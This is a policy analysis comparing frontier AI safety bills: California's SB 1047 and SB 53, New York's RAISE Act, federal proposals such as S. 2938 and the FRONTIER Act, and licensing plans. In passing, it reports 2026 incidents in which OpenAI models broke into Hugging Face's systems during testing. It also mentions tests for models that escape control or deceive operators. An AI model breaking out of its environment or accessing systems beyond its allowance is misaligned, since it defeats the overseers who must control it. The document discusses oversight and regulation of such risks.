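- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime (of intent, recklessness or gross negligence) if a person did it;
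- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third item covered much of the danger from autonomous models that MIRI found missing from the Romney framework. Harm from information was excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably find the same information elsewhere. As in S. 5616, other frontier models did not count as sources.

Before the initial training run, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer had to be able to stop training and shut down every copy under its control, though not copies that other people had downloaded. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for unreasonable risks, how it would allow for later modifications and when it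 would order a full shutdown. The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for compliance.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. It could not use or release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

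These duties covered internal use, which a licence required only for release would not. The company with three models would have had to assess its research model before the eight months of internal use began, even though it never planned to sell the model. Testing was exempt, so the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests, would not have violated this rule, but the developers might have had to report them.

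Once a model was in use, the developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of first use or release, and again every year. From 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

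### Who would have read the protocol

The developer had to publish its protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General before training. It could remove trade secrets, confidential information and details that might endanger the public, but the Attorney General could demand the full version, and the auditor could see whatever the audit required. Nobody had to approve the protocol, so the developer could start training as soon as it had published and sent it, without waiting for an official to read it.

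The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the regulations and guidance of the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body. The board would not have examined models.

If the Attorney General thought a protocol inadequate, the remedy was to ask a court for an injunction. A judge could also fine the company up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If computing accounted for all of the $300 million in the earlier example, the fines could reach $30 million and $90 million. But they applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, a company that trained a model without writing a protocol risked a court order but not this fine.

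The protocol would have mattered most in a lawsuit after a disaster. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully it had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. An unusually weak protocol would have been evidence against the company that wrote it. The threat of liability gives a solvent company a good reason to be careful, but it works less well for a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

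### How the bill changed

The rules on starting a training run changed most in June, when the bill reached the Assembly. By then the bill called the safety determination a "limited duty exemption". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because a company would have to train a model to find out whether the exemption applied but could not train the model until it knew.

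The Chamber exaggerated, because a company without an exemption could still train if it followed the other rules and no unreasonable risk remained. But it was right that the bill required a judgement about something nobody could yet test. The committee added that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill based on the idea that the largest ones are risky, and it removed the exemption. Its redraft also dropped the ban on starting a dangerous training run, but the committee did not explain why.

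The committee tightened the rules on release. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which arguably meant only that they should try not to, and the committee changed this to a clear prohibition. It also proposed that from 2028 a developer would need a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was the closest SB 1047 came to a release licence, since someone other than the developer could have withheld the certificate, but the committee insisted that its version was not a "state-sponsored licensing regime". In the final version of the bill, the auditor reported once a year and could not hold up a release.

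In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company wanted developers to publish safety protocols but decide the contents themselves. Officials would act before any harm occurred only if a company had no protocol, broke its own or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a company's poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that researchers were still working out best practices, so the state might enforce the wrong ones.

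Wiener accepted much of this in amendments on 15 August. The table draws on Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Anthropic had asked for all of these changes in some form.

| Earlier text | Text after the August amendments | Argument for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Frontier Model Division issues guidance and receives documents | No division; the Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks | A new agency would add bureaucracy and have vague powers |
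| Fines for violations that harm nobody | Fines only for harm or an imminent threat | The state should not punish companies while best practices are unsettled |
| The protocol lists specific tests before training | The developer records specific tests before use or release | Nobody can plan every test before a run that lasts months |
| "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" | Courts know this standard, and models can behave unexpectedly |
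| Certification under penalty of perjury | A signed statement of compliance | Criminal penalties are unnecessary |
| The state receives the full protocol | The public and the Attorney General receive a redacted one | The public should know how companies manage risk |
| Retraining counts by operations alone | Retraining must also cost more than $10 million | Small developers who adapt open models need protection |
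| Uniform public prices for models and computing | No pricing rule | Pricing has little to do with catastrophic risk |

Changing the testing rule weakened the review of training more than removing the division did. Companies would still have described a testing procedure before training, but the Attorney General would have learned less about which results they would treat as a warning. This was probably a realistic concession, because a model's abilities are hard to predict.

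Anthropic did not get all the changes it wanted. Operators of large computing clusters still had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and the deadline for incident reports stayed at 72 hours instead of the 15 days Anthropic had sought. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, partly because the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm had occurred.

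### The votes and the arguments

The Senate had first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the amended version on 28 August by 49 to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 9. (Other tallies differ by a vote or so.)

Supporters included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk also supported the bill. Wiener mainly argued that governments usually wait for a technology to cause harm before they act. The Assembly committee pointed out that the required risk assessments were close to what leading companies already said they did. Anthropic wrote in its August letter that a law would still help because some companies had no safety protocol and nothing stopped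 the others from misleading the public about theirs.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that national-security matters belong at the federal level. This was consistent with its chief executive's 2023 request that Congress create a licensing agency, although SB 1047 required much less than a licence. Wiener replied that he too would ideally have left the matter to Congress (IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*). Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, and the failure of S. 5616 a few months later supports that view.

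Several prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024). In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design. The California Chamber of Commerce said in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would discourage investment and weaken the country's lead in AI.

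Some open-source developers had feared that they would have to build a kill switch into models that anyone could download, but the June redraft limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The bill still made developers responsible for other people's modifications. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would have had to consider whether a modified copy might cause a critical harm, and could not have published them if the risk was unreasonable. This would have made the most capable models harder to publish than to sell. But a rule that ignored modifications would have had the same weakness that MIRI saw in counting refusal training as protection for an open model.

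### Newsom's objection to model size

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument by writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

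Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger. Like the Romney framework, SB 1047 would have missed a small biology model. The bill's cost threshold made the problem worse. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the bill applies. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill no longer applies, although the model is just as dangerous.

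The agency's power to update the compute threshold would not have solved this, because only the legislature could change the cost threshold. At the original price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so a model trained with fewer would have stayed outside the bill even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. The bill's first version was better in this respect because it also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have covered an efficient general-purpose model, though probably not a specialised biology model.

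All this is a reason to cover more models, but it does not justify leaving the largest ones without rules, which was the immediate effect of the veto. Newsom wanted regulation based on a system's "actual risks", but somebody has to test a system to discover those risks, and SB 1047 would have required the companies best able to pay for testing to do it.

His complaint about basic tasks is weaker. A general-purpose model that answers customer-service questions at one company can help with a cyberattack elsewhere, so its developer cannot judge its danger by its most ordinary use. The bill would have imposed real costs on developers of large models that proved harmless, including the cost of an annual audit. But after a satisfactory assessment, the developer could have released such a model for any purpose.

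Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). The two criticisms are compatible if one wants light rules for safe models and strict rules for dangerous models of any size, but it is hard to tell safe models from dangerous ones before anyone has tested them.

### What SB 53 kept

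Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

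SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, although it counts the computing used for later refinement. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like SB 1047, it does not cover small specialised models. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that he minded the size threshold less than his veto message implied, and that the strictness of the duties mattered more to him.

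The requirement for a written protocol remained, but the document is now called a frontier AI framework. A large developer must publish one, follow it and review it every year. When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic requested in 2024. Employees who report dangers have legal protection. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50.

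Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law omits the "kill switch" and third-party audits of the earlier proposals. The law also has no duties tied to the start of a training run and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer could conclude that its model was dangerous, say so in its report and still release it, provided that the release did not break its own framework or another law.

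SB 53 is close to the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, publication and honesty, without the third, liability for catastrophes. Anthropic warned in its August letter that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines for breaking a published promise, which helps with dishonest companies but does less about companies that promise little.

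California has also considered voluntary outside review. Under SB 813, which the state Senate passed 31 to 7, expert panels would write safety standards and certify developers, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature tried to keep the limit on deployment that California had dropped. As passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It required the developer to write a safety protocol before deployment, whereas SB 1047 required one before training. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

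Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, while the federal government was trying to displace state AI laws. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with California's wording and removed the ban on dangerous deployments. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
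| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same as SB 53 |
| Before training | Protocol, security measures and ability to shut down | No separate duty | Disclosure statement |
| At release | Assessment, safeguards and a ban on unreasonable risk | Transparency report | Transparency report |
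| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept the shorter deadline for incidents and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Filing the disclosure statement that Kwon and Casper describe is the only duty New York imposes before development, and the statement contains no safety plan for the model. The office can collect these statements and fine a company that fails to file one, but it cannot delay a training run or a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

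## Federal bills of 2025 and 2026 that require testing or let officials block release

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Under the bill, the government would run its own tests but have no power to act on the results. By contrast, the Romney group's 2024 bill, S. 5616, would have let officials block a model based on tests run by the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, combined outside assessment with a power to stop a model, though only in an emergency. Congress had enacted none of these bills by December 2026.

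### Compulsory testing under S. 2938

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce must take part in an evaluation programme, which the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up. This includes companies that download a large open model and substantially modify it. The duty begins when a company takes steps to start a training run.

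The Secretary of Energy can demand whatever the programme needs, including:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its training and design.

The 2023 proposal for a national register would have left the model and data files with the company. Officials who hold the weights can test a model much more thoroughly, but they become a target for thieves. The bill sets no rules for protecting the department's copies.

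The programme would offer standardised, classified tests of how likely a system is to escape control, deceive its operators, help an adversary make weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks found.

Some of the definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which would cover a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. Such breadth matters little while the department is only collecting data, but the definition would be a poor basis for refusing a release.

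### What a developer must do before release

Nobody may deploy a covered system without taking part in the programme and supplying what the Secretary requests. The bill contains no test that a model has to pass, although Nextgov called it a "federal approval framework" in a headline. A developer could learn from the department's report that its model helps novices make biological weapons and still release it without breaking this law. The developer might not even have to wait for the report, because the bill doesn't require testing to finish before release.

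The department might still be able to delay a release informally. The bill doesn't define participation, so officials could argue that a company that releases a model halfway through testing has stopped participating. They could also keep asking for more data, since a company with an unanswered request is arguably not complying. The ban on deployment also has no separate starting date, so for up to the first 90 days companies would have to take part in a programme that did not yet exist. A court would presumably not treat that as a freeze on every release.

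The minimum fine is $1 million a day, which was the maximum daily fine for most violations of S. 5616. It applies to refusing to take part in the programme as well as to unlawful release. If the company with three models kept its research model out of the programme for the full eight months of internal use, it would owe at least about $240 million, most of what the model cost to train. The company could argue that a model it never sells is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but US courts usually read that phrase broadly.

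After release, the department could recommend ways to contain a dangerous model, but it could not order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. It would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Licensing was the first item in the framework Hawley and Blumenthal published in 2023, but this bill requires only recommendations on it. The department would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalisation.

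Carpenter and Ezell had advised governments to improve their tests before adopting approval regulation, and S. 2938 roughly follows that order. But if the programme took the full 90 days allowed to open, the department would have only nine months of testing to base its first plan on. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

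### The discussion draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, preferred to have private auditors examine the companies. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier provisions borrowed heavily from SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

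The draft added auditors called independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license. Each large developer would hire one for a review every six months. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The standard was "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defined a catastrophe as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in certain ways, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage.

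An unfavorable audit would have had few direct consequences. The developer would have had to tell the government how it intended to respond, but could have rejected the auditor's recommendations. A court could have fined the developer up to $1 million a day and ordered it to comply, but only with duties such as hiring an auditor, opening its records and following its own framework. These provisions would not have let any official halt a release.

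The draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre, a little under seven times its present $15 million, though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described the new figure as an order of magnitude higher. But the audit rules would have expired after three years, and developers would have had a year to hire their first auditor, leaving about two years of audits. A safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

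### Three classes of developer in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the core of the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this was only seven weeks after the draft, which is fast for Congress. The bill dropped the three-year expiry date, cut the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and divided developers into three classes. Each class has its own duties and those of the class above it in the table.

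| Class | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report at or before each release; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Registration, a published safety framework, a yearly audit and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
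| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

The company with three models spends $900 million a year on training, or $2.7 billion over three years. It would probably count as large, but it would count as very large only if it spent another $7.3 billion on other AI development. Unless it did, the licensed verifiers, the most distinctive part of the June draft, would never examine it. It would still need a yearly audit, which would check only whether the company was following its own framework.

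A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering. This requirement resembles a developer licence, but the filing lists only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

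The framework could matter more. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for its contents, whereas SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the developer. The company would have to explain in the framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities and how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. It would then have to follow the framework, and the Attorney General could go to court if it didn't. Strict regulations could therefore indirectly restrict some releases, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow.

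The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. This would limit the number of companies covered as computing becomes cheaper. It would also exclude an efficient new model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it could do everything a covered model can. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the compute threshold for that reason.

No developer has to wait before releasing a model. The public report may appear at release, so officials could learn about a new model at the same time as its customers.

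### How the licensed verifiers would work

For the largest developers, the main review would be a continuing one:

1. The Under Secretary licenses a verifier that has shown its independence from the AI industry and submitted an adequate plan for assessing developers.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and uncensored records.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary on whether the company's precautions are adequate, and recommends corrections.
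4. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to the verifier, which has another seven to give an opinion on it. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings that includes this opinion.
5. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

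If the verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must also send a supplementary report within a week. Its work covers internal use as well as released models.

The bill keeps the June draft's test, under which a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers must consider the probability and size of both, which suggests a comparison of expected values. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, or $10 billion if the verifier values each life at $10 million. On that calculation, the model would pass without further safeguards if its anticipated benefits were $20 billion.

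Many people would refuse that bargain, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count. It also requires less mitigation as a model becomes more useful, whereas under S. 5616 only the risk counted. The argument for weighing benefits is that a rule that ignored them could let a tiny risk block a model that would save many lives. But the test's result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the verifier thought the chance of a pandemic was one in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to $1 billion, and there would be no past cases to show which estimate was better.

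King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. The bill licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so verifiers' methods can change with the technology. It closely resembles the regulatory markets Hadfield and Clark proposed and has the same weakness, which is that developers can look for a lenient verifier.

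The bill addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Losing the licence is a serious threat to a firm whose whole business depends on it. However, officials might discover the mistake only after a disaster, and victims could rarely sue the verifier, because it is immune except for wilful misconduct.

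The verifiers would also take time to appear. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers then have at least a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, which makes about a year and a half even if everything goes smoothly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had backed S. 5616, expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop. It objected that the bill would immediately override state laws on the same subjects and would leave the decision to release a dangerous model "in the hands of the developers".

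ARI is mostly right on the second point. Failing the benefit test is not itself a violation. A very large developer must describe how it will respond to its verifier's recommendations, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to carry them out. Unless the planned release breaks the developer's own framework, the government would have to use an emergency order to block it.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is much broader than the one in S. 5616, which covered only deployment. The Secretary could stop a training run, or halt internal use of a research model that its developer never plans to sell. An order could also be limited to particular customers or uses, and could come long after release, neither of which S. 5616 allowed.

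The procedure starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there isn't time. Once served with the order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.

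The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, which in this example might leave five days. If the Secretary missed that deadline, a second provisional order would require materially different facts, so the department could lose control of a model that was still dangerous.

Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts may hear only constitutional challenges, so a Secretary who misjudged a harmless model could keep it off the market for weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Once the order is final, a federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but suing does not automatically suspend the order. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

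An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so it does not bind someone working independently with downloaded weights. To be effective for an open model, the order would have to come before release, when the developer may not yet have had to publish anything about it.

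The bill is unclear about how urgent a danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. Read literally, these definitions cover a present risk of a catastrophe that could be years away. A Secretary who wanted to act early would probably rely on that reading. A court might hold that "imminent" must narrow the definition, since otherwise every model with a material catastrophic risk would qualify.

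The 2026 hack of Hugging Face's systems killed nobody and apparently did nothing like $1 billion of damage, so officials would have needed evidence that the same model might do something far worse before issuing an emergency order under the bill. The bill's reporting duty could have been more useful. Developers would have to report loss of control over a model, which counts as a critical safety incident, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. A report prompted by the alert of 27 June would have reached officials about three weeks before OpenAI told the public, but OpenAI's staff let the test continue and might not have thought there was anything to report.

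After that incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Another bipartisan bill in July, responding to the same incident, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported. The bill might conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other law used for that purpose would have to refer expressly to the FRONTIER Act.

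### The Senate negotiations of September 2026

The Senate was meanwhile working on its own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The text was still unpublished on 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so the early accounts rest on what Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks told Reuters.

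Senate negotiators described a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though the negotiators had not settled how much power it would have. They also wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

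Rozen's sources said that a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government's order would take effect at once, so the developer would have to keep the model off the market while it sued. If an order instead took effect only after the judge ruled, the company could release the model in the meantime, which would make the case nearly pointless for an open model. In mid-September, it was not known which arrangement the Senate would choose.

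The duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047, which required reasonable care and left courts to judge it, mostly after something had gone wrong. The senators were also considering letting the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That could let officials check those steps while there might still be time to prevent a disaster. But a company that had to provide proof only on request could presumably release a model without it if nobody asked. None of these reports mentions a routine filing or a waiting period before release.

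The senators described the testing differently. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not have covered the summer's incidents, which had just brought Congress back to the subject and all involved models breaking into computer systems.

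On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more internal and external examination of models before deployment. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would provide part of this, but only for the largest developers, and they would not have to finish before a release.

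Democrats in both chambers have since proposed other plans. Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House draft would rely on lawsuits after an injury, as Hawley had suggested in 2023, and would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

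### The bills compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Power over a model | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 2938 | Training above 10^26 operations, from the first steps towards a run | The Energy Department tests; the developer decides on release | Release is unlawful without participation, but there is no pass mark | Introduced in September 2025 and referred to committee; not enacted |
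| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations, with audits above $500 million in revenue | A licensed auditor assesses; the developer decides on release | None to halt a release | Discussion draft; core frontier provisions moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with licensed verifiers only for the largest developers | A verifier assesses; the developer decides unless the Secretary of Commerce intervenes | Emergency orders against training, internal use or release | Introduced in July 2026; not enacted |
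| Homeland Security shutdown bill | A system considered capable of catastrophic harm | The Department of Homeland Security | Order to shut the system down | Introduced in July 2026; not enacted |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Still under negotiation in September | Block on release, with a right to challenge it in court | No text published by mid-September; not enacted |

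## Proposals that require permission before training begins

A few proposals would require a company to get an official's consent before starting a training run, which S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would not. Two advocacy groups published detailed proposals of this kind in 2024. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would stop all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules for it.

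### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, which backed both the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and S. 5616, also wrote a much stricter model bill for Congress, the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which it published in April 2024. The bill would have created the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems into tiers of low, medium, high and extremely high concern, based on how likely they were to cause a large-scale disaster.

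A developer would need a permit before training a high-concern system and further permission to deploy it. The agency would judge whether the applicant's safety and security precautions were good enough for the risks. Makers of narrow products, such as self-driving cars or fraud-detection software, could get a quick exemption by filling in a short form.

A developer could start training a medium-concern system without a permit, but had to keep testing it during the run. If the system turned out to have the abilities of a high-concern one, the developer had to stop and apply for a permit. This is sensible because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, and the agency doesn't have to guess them correctly. But it relies on the developer to run the tests honestly, even though a bad result would leave an expensive model half finished.

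The agency could also order a halt in an emergency. No member of Congress introduced the model bill. Eight months later the group praised S. 5616, which required no permit, presumably because a bill backed by five senators looked more likely to become law.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and license less powerful systems. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three kinds of licence:

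- a compute licence for operators of large data centres, which would have to keep track of their chips and check who their customers are;
- a training licence for a developer that plans a run above a compute threshold;
- an application licence for a developer that wants to put an approved model to a new use that extends its abilities.

An applicant for a training licence would register the technical details of the run, predict what the model will be able to do, and describe its safety precautions and shutdown mechanisms. The regulator could change the plan before approving it. *Certified Safe* asks for similar forecasts, but ControlAI's application licence does more to cover models that change after approval. A company might need permission to connect its commercial model to powerful new tools, even if it had not retrained the model. The regulator would have to decide which uses count as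 new, and a popular model could have thousands of possible new uses.

Some systems would be illegal whatever licence the developer held, including AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of the computing environment it runs in. A training run that produced such a system would presumably have to stop even if the regulator had approved it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 would probably have fallen under the second ban.

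### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that British legislators have a bill with the same aim.

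The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause other advanced AI and then put it under a licensing system.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

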